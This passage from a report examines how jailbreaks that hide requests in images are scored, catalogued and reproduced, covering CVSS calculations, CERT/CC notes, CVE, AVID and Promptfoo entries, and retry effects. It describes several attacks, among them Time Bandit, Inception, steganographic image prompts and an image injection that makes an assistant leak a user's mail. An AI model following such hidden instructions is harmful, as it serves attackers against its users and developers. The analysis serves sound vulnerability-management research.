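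An older type, CWE-1039, covers software that uses machine learning to recognise things such as images or sounds and doesn't properly handle inputs altered to make it misidentify them. It fits the attack by Nie and colleagues, which made models mistake photographs for different scenes. It fits jailbreaks less well, because a model that follows text in a picture has usually read it correctly, and an optimised image can make a model less likely to refuse without making it misidentify anything.

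Two other lists would classify a hidden-image jailbreak differently from each other. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that is unrelated to the ATLAS Challenge, has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, the first risk on the list. Cattell and colleagues mention both lists as prominent efforts but conclude that machine-learning practitioners have not agreed on a common classification of harms.

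An entry in CWE, ATLAS or OWASP is not evidence that a particular product is vulnerable. Spring and colleagues describe a scale from one vulnerable computer, to a vulnerability in a product, to a category of vulnerabilities. CVE records belong in the middle of this scale, and entries in the other three lists belong at the broad end. A report that a chatbot is "vulnerable to OWASP LLM01" therefore identifies only a general risk, and a reader needs test results for that chatbot to know whether it is vulnerable.

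### Two severity scores

CVSS version 3.1 describes an attack with eight metrics, which people write as a string of abbreviations. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker can be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what access it needs (PR) and whether another user has to do something (UI). Three describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope (S), records whether the damage extends beyond the authority of the component that has the flaw. If it doesn't, the formulas are

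impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

Each metric rating has a fixed value. A high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0. If the impact is zero, the score is zero however easy the attack is. Otherwise the score is the sum of the impact and exploitability results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

A user might hide a harmful request in a picture, upload it in their own session and get the answer. This attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no special access and involves no other user, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest the formula allows. But it doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so its impact is zero and the score is 0.0.

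In the second case, an attacker sends someone a picture with hidden instructions. The recipient asks an assistant about the picture, and the assistant sends the recipient's mail to the attacker. The full description is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. Because the recipient has to act, the last factor of the exploitability falls from 0.85 to 0.62:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835,

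impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.

The total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5, in the medium range. This attack is harder to carry out than the first one, and all of its severity comes from the stolen mail.

CVSS measures damage to a system and its data, not what a person might do with a model's answer. A jailbreak that produced a working recipe for a nerve agent would score 0.0, while one that exposed a holiday itinerary could score 6.5, even if both images hid their text in the same way. A score of zero therefore means that the attack falls outside what CVSS measures, and the jailbreak may still be harmful.

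Both scores depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

| Case | Change in the description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| User jailbreaks their own session | None | 0.0 |
| User jailbreaks their own session | Scorer counts the broken safety rule as a low loss of integrity | 5.3 |
| Picture makes an assistant leak mail | None | 6.5 |
| Picture makes an assistant leak mail | Assistant opens the picture without the user asking | 7.5 |
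| Picture makes an assistant leak mail | Scorer treats the attack as complex because it often fails | 5.3 |

The second row is the most contentious. Integrity normally refers to tampering with data or a system, and a jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged. But anyone who regards a model's refusals as a protected function could argue that the attacker has interfered with it. Accepting that argument raises the jailbreak's score from zero to that of a mail theft that often fails.

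As the last row shows, CVSS captures little about an attack's probability of success. Attack complexity has only two settings, low and high, so an attack that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time could get the same score. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues for a standard way to describe the severity of jailbreaks because developers will never eliminate them and organisations need to decide which to deal with first. A useful measure would have to cover how dangerous the answers are and how reliably the attack obtains them.

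### Three jailbreaks that CERT/CC recorded

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and suppliers deal with vulnerabilities, publishes vulnerability notes under its own numbering system. According to Spring and colleagues, some of those notes cover vulnerabilities outside the scope of the CVE list. In 2025, it published two notes on three jailbreaks. All three used only text, but the notes are the best guide to how an official body might record one that used an image.

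CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that exploits a model's confusion about what historical period a conversation takes place in. CERT/CC repeated the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the testers' prompt for violating its usage policies but then answered it anyway.

The CERT/CC note calls the jailbreak a vulnerability and reports that OpenAI has mitigated it. It contains no CVE identifier, success rate or fixed version. It lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no formal statement from the company, although it quotes a spokesperson. The attack worked when CERT/CC tried it, but readers can't tell from the note which version of ChatGPT-4o was vulnerable or how much the mitigation reduced the risk.

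CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes "Inception", a jailbreak that places one fictional scenario inside another, and a second jailbreak that asks a model how it should not reply. CERT/CC lists eight services as affected by the first and seven by the second, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them, which CERT/CC takes as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rates the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but more serious if a determined attacker used them to produce malware or phishing emails. That assessment includes harm someone might do with the answers, which CVSS leaves out.

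DeepSeek disagreed with the classification, stating that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and that the internal details the model appeared to reveal were hallucinations. The note accordingly gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although CERT/CC's description lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The status field therefore reflects whether the company accepts that it has a vulnerability. Someone who read only that field would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had failed. Six other companies have the status "Unknown".

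An earlier case followed the same pattern. Cattell and colleagues describe how the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the weakness, but it received no CVE identifier.

### CVE records that involve images

Web searches turn up no CVE record that identifies instructions in an image as the vulnerability. The CVE list is too long for such searches to rule one out, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) might describe an image attack simply as prompt injection. None of the four newest entries on GCVE's page for CWE-1427, the weakness category for prompt injection, mentions an image.

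The closest record is NVD's *CVE-2026-12491*, which concerns vLLM, an open-source library for running language models. The library mishandled orientation data in photographs and transparency data in PNG images. Converting an image to red, green and blue values could discard or change its transparency, so the model could receive a distorted image and misinterpret it. Red Hat submitted the record in June 2026.

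The flaw in this record means that a model may receive a different image from the one a person sees. Trail of Bits exploited the same kind of difference with images that change when shrunk. An attacker might be able to hide writing in transparent areas in a similar way, though the record doesn't describe hidden instructions or a jailbreak. An image problem like this suits the CVE list because it is a file-processing fault in an identifiable library, and the maintainers can fix it without retraining a model.

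NVD's *CVE-2025-61589 Detail* describes a flaw that let attackers use images to steal data. Versions 1.6 and below of Cursor, a code editor with AI features, displayed images embedded in diagrams. An attacker who had already carried out a prompt injection could make the editor request an image from the attacker's server and send private data along with the request. The attacker's instructions could have arrived as ordinary text. A search for CVE records that mention both "image" and "prompt injection" will find cases like this, which are not evidence of hidden-image attacks.

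### The dispute over identifiers for models

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues against assigning CVE identifiers to models in almost all cases. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database and the visitor extracts private records, the fault lies with the website, because the database did what it was designed to do. Similarly, NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model processes its input as it was trained to, and that the application around it should have detected the malicious request or limited its effects.

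NVIDIA proposes that anyone considering an identifier for a model ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help people find and repair it. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is nearly always no. It makes one possible exception for a model that someone deliberately sabotaged through its training data, because the sabotaged weights are a specific file that people can track.

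The comparison with a database works well for the assistant that leaks mail, because its developer chose to give the model access to private messages, let it process a stranger's picture and allow it to send data out, and can change each of those decisions. It works less well for a jailbreak, because developers train models, unlike databases, to refuse harmful requests, and they advertise the results. A model that complies because the request is in a picture has failed at something its developer intended it to do. The same company often makes both the model and the application in a hosted chatbot, so moving the blame from one to the other leaves that company responsible.

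The evidence on NVIDIA's second question is mixed. The CERT/CC note on "Inception" supports NVIDIA's view that such weaknesses belong to models in general, since one attack worked on eight services. But in experiments by Azulay and colleagues, the symbol cipher's success rate ranged from 8.2% on GPT-5.2 to 97.5% on Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that could help a company choose between these models.

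Spring and colleagues instead asked how assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning would affect vulnerability management, from discovery and reporting to disclosure and response. They considered flaws in learning algorithms separately from flaws in individual trained models. Academic researchers knew a great deal about such flaws, but had no clear way to communicate with the people who ran the affected systems. A shared identifier could give both groups a common way to refer to a flaw, and would introduce researchers to practical questions such as which systems need attention first.

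Their argument is about communication, so it doesn't require every jailbreak to meet a strict definition of a vulnerability. The CVE rules of the time were also looser and left CNAs largely free to decide what counted. The main drawback is extra work for everyone who uses the list. A security team that received a record for each new way of disguising text in a picture would have to assess all of them, often without being able to act on them.

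Cattell and colleagues prefer a separate system. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, whether or not it affects security. Developers would publish that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document describing what a model is for. Anyone could report a departure from it, an automated process would check whether the behaviour was reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A hidden-image jailbreak would count as a flaw if the developer had stated that the model refuses such requests in any form.

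This avoids the argument about security policy, but the decision depends on the developer's own description. A company could reduce the number of valid reports by promising less. The proposal includes a way to widen the scope to common uses the developer did not foresee, and the panel could also help.

Cattell and colleagues also propose judging many reports statistically. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Similarly, a report that an image disguise works on, say, 40% of requests would be more useful than a screenshot of one success. AI-specific databases such as AVID and Promptfoo's LMVD already collect material that has no CVE identifier.

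The CVE Program has not settled which of these cases should receive identifiers. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) mention a planned series of blog posts on which AI problems were in scope. Its AI working group then surveyed members on the question, and the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results". By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook covers prompt injection, among other problems, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The group's view is close to NVIDIA's, but it doesn't exclude models altogether.

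#### Bug bounties

OpenAI has a bug-bounty programme on the platform Bugcrowd, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cattell and colleagues describe the programme as one for flaws in infrastructure. OpenAI's CVE policy similarly separates security reports from reports about model behaviour.

Companies have reasons to exclude jailbreaks from bug bounty programmes. A bounty normally pays for a distinct flaw that the company can confirm and fix. Someone who found one successful way to disguise a harmful request could submit dozens of variations, and the company would have to decide which were new. To confirm each report, it would have to try the attack repeatedly and have the results judged. Paying for each success would also reward people for producing harmful material.

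The exclusion can leave people who find jailbreaks without an obvious place to report them. David Kuszmar, who discovered "Time Bandit" in November 2024, contacted OpenAI and was referred to Bugcrowd, according to heise online's *ChatGPT* article. SC Media reports that he went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified the company on 16 December and published its note on 30 January. OpenAI's later policy mentions dedicated channels for safety reports.

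Cattell and colleagues note that formal disclosure also lets researchers who report flaws show good faith and avoid legal conflicts. Clear rules may matter even more for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because testing a jailbreak means asking a model for forbidden material, which looks much like misuse.

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone outside the developer could act on a record. The CVE rules recommend disclosure and an identifier when a vulnerability requires other parties to act or assess their risk. A person chatting with a hosted model can do nothing about a hidden-image jailbreak, but a company that builds a product on that model could add an output filter or choose a different model. Anyone running a copy of an open model has to defend it without the developer's help. The case for an official record is strongest for these companies and people running open models,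 provided that the record includes the success rate and test conditions they need to assess their risk.

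## How AI-specific databases record them

A jailbreak that has no CVE record may still appear in a database made for AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects evidence of failures in AI models and products, including failures unrelated to security. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, runs a database of published research whose entries have identifiers beginning with LMVD. AVID's format suits hidden-image jailbreaks better, but Promptfoo's database has the clearest examples. Its best-known entry on them leaves out several important results.

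### AVID's reports and vulnerabilities

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs AVID. AVID's *Database* separates reports from vulnerabilities. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, with supporting evidence, while a vulnerability is a failure that recurs. One vulnerability is gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, two reports support it with measurements from different contexts, using different data and metrics. Similarly, if several teams jailbroke the same model with typographic images, each result could be a report, and the model's general tendency to follow instructions in such images could be a vulnerability.

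AVID has four types of report, which contain increasing amounts of quantitative evidence. The last column of the table gives an example of how each could apply to a hidden-image jailbreak.

| Type | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Qualitative, from one sample or a handful | A screenshot of a chatbot following a request in an image |
| Advisory | Qualitative, from several incidents | An account of the same image attack working for several users |
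| Measurement | Quantitative, with data and a metric | An attack success rate on 159 requests |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | A success rate significantly higher for images than for text |

AVID's definition of a detection doesn't specify a test. For a hidden-image jailbreak, one reasonable choice would be to compare the success rates for images and text. Suppose an attack succeeds on a share *p*₁ of *n* requests sent as images and a share *p*₂ of *n* requests sent as text, and *p* is the average of the two shares. A standard test computes

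*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the true rates were equal, *z* would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. In the experiment by Azulay and colleagues on Claude Haiku 4.5, the symbol cipher succeeded on 40.9% of 159 requests and its text control on 10.7%, so *z* is about 6.2. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, InternVL3-8B complied with 6 of 100 requests presented as images and 3 of 100 presented as text, so *z* is only about 1.0. Both results would count as measurements, but by this test only the first could be a detection. The formula treats the image and text results as independent samples. Because both experiments used the same requests in each form, a test that compared results request by request would be more precise.

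A high type doesn't guarantee good evidence. Tests of FigStep on GPT-4o found success rates of 33.0% and 6.2%, and both would qualify as measurements even though the tests used different judges and requests.

#### AVID's taxonomy

AVID also classifies failures by three domains (security, ethics and performance) and six stages of development, from understanding the business need to deployment (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

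A hidden-image jailbreak is hard to place in this scheme. The security domain has a "model bypass" category, with subcategories for adversarial examples, insufficient training data and bad features. An optimised image is an adversarial example. A typographic image is a less obvious example, because the model usually reads the words correctly. "Insufficient training data" would fit if the model complied because its safety data was mostly text, but researchers haven't established that this is the cause. Someone filing the report would therefore have to guess why the attack worked. They could also put the harmful answer under toxicity, in the ethics domain.

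AVID no longer relies on this scheme alone. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar describes a library of classification schemes that lets users sort the same reports by CVSS score, by MITRE ATLAS technique or by a scheme of their own. A hidden-image jailbreak would be simplest to classify under ATLAS's entry for jailbreaking, because that doesn't require anyone to identify the cause.

### What AVID contained in March 2026

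AVID originally covered all kinds of machine learning. In 2026, its maintainers rebuilt it around general-purpose AI, meaning language models and other generative models, and the tools and products people build on them. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports on its website. By 23 March 2026, AVID listed 740 reports, of which 707 had 2026 identifiers, numbered up to 709 with two missing.

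| Source of 2026 reports | Number | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the testing tool garak | 511 | Measurement |
| CVE records | 93 | Advisory |
| Disclosed jailbreaks and prompt injections | 66 | 54 measurements, 12 issues |
| Other disclosures | 30 | 28 advisories, 2 issues |
| Benchmark runs | 7 | Measurement |

None of these reports is a detection. The only five detections in AVID date from 2022 and concern social bias in language models.

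The total greatly exaggerates how many separate failures AVID covers. Garak is a program that sends a model sets of test prompts, called probes, and AVID files a separate report for each probe on each model. The 511 scans cover only six models, five with 88 reports each and one with 71. The report titles give the model and the probe but not the result, so the number of reports doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

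AVID has paused adding vulnerability records because, according to Majumdar, people who work on AI have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and AVID wants to help settle a definition first. The CVE Program has run into the same problem. Until AVID resumes, it will not group reports into a vulnerability record, even if a dozen document the same weakness to images. The 39 existing vulnerability records date from 2022 and 2023. At least one covers a flaw that never got a CVE identifier, the weakness in Cylance's malware detector.

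#### Image-borne jailbreaks in AVID

No title in the March 2026 list mentions a jailbreak carried by an input image, though some mention images for other reasons. Nine reports concern jailbreaks of DALL-E 3 and Sora, where the images and video are the models' output. Garak's "MarkdownImageExfil" probe, judging by its name, checks whether a model will write an image link that leaks data, much like the Cursor flaw. One CVE record concerns ImagePromptTemplate, a software component that exposed system information.

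The title "OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass" is the hardest to interpret. It could refer to an image that a user uploads or one that ChatGPT generates. Even if it refers to an uploaded image, getting an explicit image past a filter is different from hiding a request in an image.

By contrast, AVID has many text jailbreaks that disguise a request with Morse code, phonetic spelling, invisible characters and other methods. The lack of image attacks probably reflects AVID's sources, which are mostly garak scans, text jailbreaks and CVE records. CVE records rarely cover jailbreaks of any kind. The gap is weak evidence that image attacks are rare, since researchers have published many of them. A report could also describe an image attack without mentioning it in the title, and AVID planned a new release every week or two, so later reports may include one.

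### Promptfoo's database

Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* had 985 entries covering 1,119 models on 28 November 2026. Each entry summarises published security research. New papers go into a queue, and a person must review and approve each entry before Promptfoo publishes it. The review doesn't include rerunning the experiments. Promptfoo presents the figures as the researchers reported them unless an entry states that someone has verified them independently.

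Not all of the 985 entries describe vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the front page listed a study of how to make models refuse fewer harmless requests, a benchmark for software that removes personal details from scanned documents, and a system for keeping users' data apart on shared processors. It also listed Repeat-After-Me, the prompt injection attack that adds a line of text to a document image. According to Promptfoo's summary, the attack's developers tested it on constructed tasks, so the entry is not a report of attacks on real users.

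#### Who owns it

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform for running AI agents, once the deal was final. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported the agreement the same day and said the terms were undisclosed. Web searches turn up no later statement from either company that the sale has closed. The headline of The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes Promptfoo's tool as already part of OpenAI, but a headline is poor evidence that a sale has closed.

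OpenAI is therefore the agreed buyer and may already be the owner. If it is the owner, it controls a database that lists weaknesses in its own models and its competitors'. That would be a conflict of interest, although it wouldn't mean that any particular entry is wrong.

### The "Hidden Image Jailbreak" entry

Promptfoo's entry LMVD-37b7539b summarises the paper by Wang and colleagues on the Implicit Jailbreak Attack, which uses LSB steganography. The entry treats the hidden data as a proven cause of the jailbreak, although the paper doesn't establish that the models read the request from the image. It also differs from the paper in several details.

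| Subject | Entry | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Over 90% on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.4% to 96.4% on GPT-4o, 92.6% to 95.1% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 63.0% to 65.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Queries | Average of 3 | Averages of 2.1 to 2.3 across the three models, with a limit of five |
| Models | Six, in a single list | Three with full tests, three with one sample response each |
| Version of GPT-4o | Not given | The version of 20 November 2024 |
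| Typed prompt | A request to describe the image | A fictional task that tells the model to extract a hidden message |
| Mitigations | Four | No test of any of the four |

#### The success rate

The entry takes the figure of "over 90%" almost word for word from the paper's abstract. The figure is accurate for Gemini 1.5 Pro on all three test sets and for GPT-4o on two of them. The table gives the attack success rates in percent for each set and for all requests combined.

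| Test set | Requests | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 750 | 91.20 | 95.07 | 65.87 |
| SafeBench | 500 | 96.40 | 94.60 | 63.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench, reduced | 1,180 | 81.44 | 92.63 | 65.78 |
| All three | 2,430 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 65.2 |

Based on the arithmetic, the paper seems to have swapped two table captions. If so, GPT-4o's overall rate is below 90%, because its lowest result is on the largest set. With the captions as printed, the rate would be 91.7%.

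The difference for GPT-4o, between 87% and 91%, is too small to affect whether the model should be considered safe. The missing result for Qwen matters more. Promptfoo lists Qwen among the tested models but doesn't give its rate, so a reader could easily assume that the attack works on it over 90% of the time as well. The entry also doesn't mention that the attack was limited to five tries per request or that the researchers used their own filters.

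#### The models

Promptfoo says that its entries name only models that the source paper explicitly evaluated. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL barely meet this rule, since the paper gives only one response from each, all to the same request. In AVID's terms, the evidence on these three models would count as an issue, and the evidence on the other three as a measurement. Anyone comparing models would need to know this difference, but the entry puts all six in a single list. The database's total of 1,119 models may include many similar cases.

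The evidence on InternVL is especially weak because the model's one response relied on an encoded copy of the request in the typed prompt. That makes it a text jailbreak, but the entry lists the model as affected by a hidden image. The paper also identifies the version that responded as 2 in some places and 2.5 in others, while the entry lists version 2 without mentioning the discrepancy.

Leaving out the GPT-4o version could mislead readers who compare entries. Promptfoo's *Dual Stego MLLM Jailbreak* (2025), the entry on Odysseus, also lists GPT-4o but specifies the version of 6 August 2024. The two teams attacked versions released more than three months apart.

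#### The typed prompt

In the entry's example, a user attaches a picture containing a hidden request and asks the model only to describe the image. This prompt doesn't appear in the paper's text, and the prompt in the appendix is much longer.

The entry describes a far more alarming attack than the paper does. It implies that a model will notice a hidden request by itself while answering an ordinary question, which would let anyone plant such requests in pictures that other people upload. The paper contains no evidence of this. In its attack, the user has to tell the model to look for the message, so a filter on typed text could detect that instruction, although the researchers' own filter seldom did. Anyone who followed the entry to reproduce the attack would be testing a different one, and a failure would not be evidence against the paper.

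#### The mitigations

Promptfoo recommends detecting steganography in images, checking that the image and text are consistent, filtering the two together, and adversarial training. These are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test them, so they are general advice rather than known remedies. Detecting steganography wouldn't help if the model was getting the request from an encoded copy in the typed text.

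The entry leaves out two more practical defences: re-encoding or resizing the image, and filtering the model's output. The Odysseus entry does recommend resizing images and altering them in other ways.

### How the entry changed

In May 2026, Promptfoo's entry gave the paper's correct title but the wrong preprint number. The number dated from May 2024, a year before the paper came out, and belonged to a different document. Promptfoo had corrected the error by 1 December.

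The December version also has a section on the evidence, where Promptfoo explains that it has not rated the severity, that the LMVD number is an internal identifier and not an official CVE identifier, and that independent reproduction "is not documented". The last point means only that Promptfoo has no record of another team obtaining the result, not that anyone tried and failed.

These additions make the entry much harder to mistake for a confirmed vulnerability in a product. But Promptfoo corrected only the information about the entry's source, not the summary of that source, and left the description, example prompt, mitigations and claim of "over 90%" unchanged. There is no sign that the planned sale to OpenAI influenced the changes. The entry still includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the new cautions apply equally to every developer's models.

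The entry on Odysseus already carried similar cautions in August 2026. It described the paper as a preprint with no peer-review status given in the source, although Li and colleagues had presented it at the NDSS security conference in February. So Promptfoo's labels can understate the evidence for an attack as well as overstate it. The entry also lists as affected any product that accepts images and lets users define their own tools, a much broader group than the four systems the team tested.

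Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for a database of 985. Checking a random sample of 50 entries against their papers would give an estimate of the share with serious errors, with a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points. Until someone does this, it is safest to use an LMVD entry only to find the paper.

### AVID, LMVD and CVE compared

The three systems record different things, so the same attack can look quite different in each.

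| | AVID | LMVD | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | One occurrence of a failure (report) or a recurring failure (vulnerability) | The findings of a published study | A vulnerability in one or more products |
| Evidence required | From a single sample to a statistical test, depending on the report type | A public research source and human review of the summary | A decision by a CVE Numbering Authority and at least one public reference |
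| Severity | CVSS scores where someone has mapped them | None | Usually a CVSS score |
| Affected versions | Often a specific model, but many jailbreak reports cover "multiple models" | Models in the study, sometimes with a version | At least one product, normally with versions or dates |
| Fix status | No fixed version or repair status in the main list | Suggested mitigations, with no record of whether anyone applied them | Fixed versions, where they exist |

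A CVE record is the most useful of the three for repairing a system, but few hidden-image jailbreaks are likely to get one. An LMVD entry is easy to find and covers attacks that have no CVE identifier, but it can't show whether a product is still vulnerable. An AVID measurement could be the best record of a hidden-image jailbreak, because it can identify the exact model and include the data behind a success rate. The report would still need to specify the judge, the number of tries and the typed prompt for readers to interpret that rate.

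The databases also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some flaws twice. The 93 AVID reports based on CVE records, for example, describe flaws already in the CVE list. Majumdar describes programs that import CVE records and MITRE ATLAS case studies into AVID's format, and another that uses an AI agent to turn any single web page into a draft report. If someone gave this last program the page for LMVD-37b7539b, AVID could end up with a report that looked like a second source for the attack but relied on the same paper and repeated Promptfoo's errors. There is no sign of this in the March 2026 list, but anyone who finds an attack in two databases should check whether both entries are based on the same experiment.

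### Incident databases

An incident database records harm that happened or nearly happened, whereas AVID, LMVD and CVE mainly record weaknesses. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, it had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest.

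According to AVID, the AI Incident Database collects accounts of deployed systems failing, while AVID also aims to include enough detail about particular models and datasets for others to reproduce a failure. Some of AVID's older records are closer to incident reports, describing real accidents such as a security robot falling into a fountain. AVID now labels these as legacy entries.

A laboratory jailbreak might qualify as what the AI Incident Database calls an "issue", meaning a potential or anticipated harm. It is not an incident, because nobody has suffered or narrowly escaped harm. AVID uses "issue" differently, for a report based on only a few samples.

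Even a jailbreak that led to real harm could be hard to record. The taxonomy of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires four elements: someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Suppose a fraudster used a hidden-image jailbreak to get a chatbot to write a fake invoice, and a business paid it. The victim and the loss would be easy to identify, but the chatbot's link to the loss would be hard to prove without the provider's record of the conversation.

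A report in the AI Incident Database might not mention the image used in an attack. The database's main fields cover the date, the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed, but not the method of attack. Contributors can add technical causes under separate classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only the main fields. Someone searching the database for harm from hidden-image jailbreaks could therefore miss a case that is in it.

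## Reproducing a reported attack

Another team reproduces a reported attack by using the same method and getting the same result. Running the method on a newer model is a retest, which shows whether that model has the same weakness but not whether the original result was right. Hidden-image jailbreaks are hard to reproduce because their success rates depend on many experimental details, some of which only the model's provider knows.

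### What has to match

The second team needs the original pictures, typed prompts and system prompt. It also has to match the conditions in the table.

| Condition | What to match | How a difference can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version of a hosted model, or the exact weights of an open one | The developer may have added safety training or made the model better at reading pictures |
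| Image handling | File format, compression, cropping and resizing | Resizing destroys LSB data, but it can also make hidden writing appear |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code or call outside programs | A program can extract hidden data that an image encoder can't |
| Filters | Every check on the input and output, including the provider's own | A text filter can block a typed request and miss the same request in an image |
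| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum answer length and similar settings | A short limit can cut an answer off before it reaches the harmful part |
| Test set | The exact list of requests | FigStep succeeded on over 80% of SafeBench's advice requests with GPT-4o, but on 7.4% of the others |
| Number of tries | The limit, and whether the prompt changes between tries | An attack that works 10% of the time succeeds on 41% of requests within five tries |
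| Judge | The judge's version, instructions and passing score | A judge that accepts 4 out of 5 counts more successes than one that requires a 5 |

Outsiders can't match all of these conditions on a hosted model, partly because the provider can change them without notice. A chatbot's website may also use a different system prompt and different tools from the developer interface to the same model. A tester can discover some of this with harmless inputs, such as a picture with lettering in several sizes, which shows roughly how much detail survives resizing.

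With an open model, the tester can keep the weights, the image-processing code and the settings fixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models with the same training can be vulnerable to different attacks, so the exact weights matter.

### Sampling settings and repeated tries

A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. If *z*ᵢ is the score, or logit, of token *i*, its probability is

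*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses or complies. For one request, refusing scores 3 points higher than complying, and for another, complying scores 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model complies with the first request 5% of the time and the second 95% of the time. At a temperature of 2, those rates are 18% and 82%. The average success rate for a single try is 50% at both temperatures. But the average chance of at least one success in five tries rises from 61% at a temperature of 1 to 82% at a temperature of 2, because the request that the model nearly always refused has a reasonable chance of succeeding at the higher temperature.

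In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 responses under each of 49 combinations of settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. A reproduction that uses the original number of tries but a different temperature could therefore get a very different rate.

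If the tries are independent, a 10% chance per try becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, within five tries. The calculation also works in reverse. The Implicit Jailbreak Attack succeeded on 91.2% of HADES requests with GPT-4o within five tries, which would correspond to a chance per try of

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.912)^(1/5) ≈ 38%.

This assumes that every request is equally hard. If the attack always worked on 91.2% of the requests and never on the rest, the success rate for a single try would also be 91.2%. Other mixtures of easy and hard requests give averages between 38% and 91.2%. So 38% is the lowest possible average, as long as the prompt stays the same and the tries are independent.

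Neither condition held in the actual experiment, because the attack revised its prompt after each failure. The chance of success could therefore change from try to try and depend on earlier results. Suppose the original prompt worked 10% of the time and the four revisions worked 25%, 40%, 50% and 57% of the time. The attack would again succeed on about 91% of requests within five tries, but a team that sent only the original prompt would measure a 10% success rate. Researchers could prevent this confusion by publishing the success rate after each try.

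Comparisons between attacks are also misleading when the attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own text attack and 31% for an older one called GCG. The study collected one response per request for GCG and 392 for the new attack, then used a scoring model to choose the most promising of the 392. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the figures don't show which attack is more effective.

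Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which had about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, a hidden-image experiment that allows five tries should also allow five for the plain typed request. Otherwise, successes that come from repetition will look like effects of the picture.

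### Small samples

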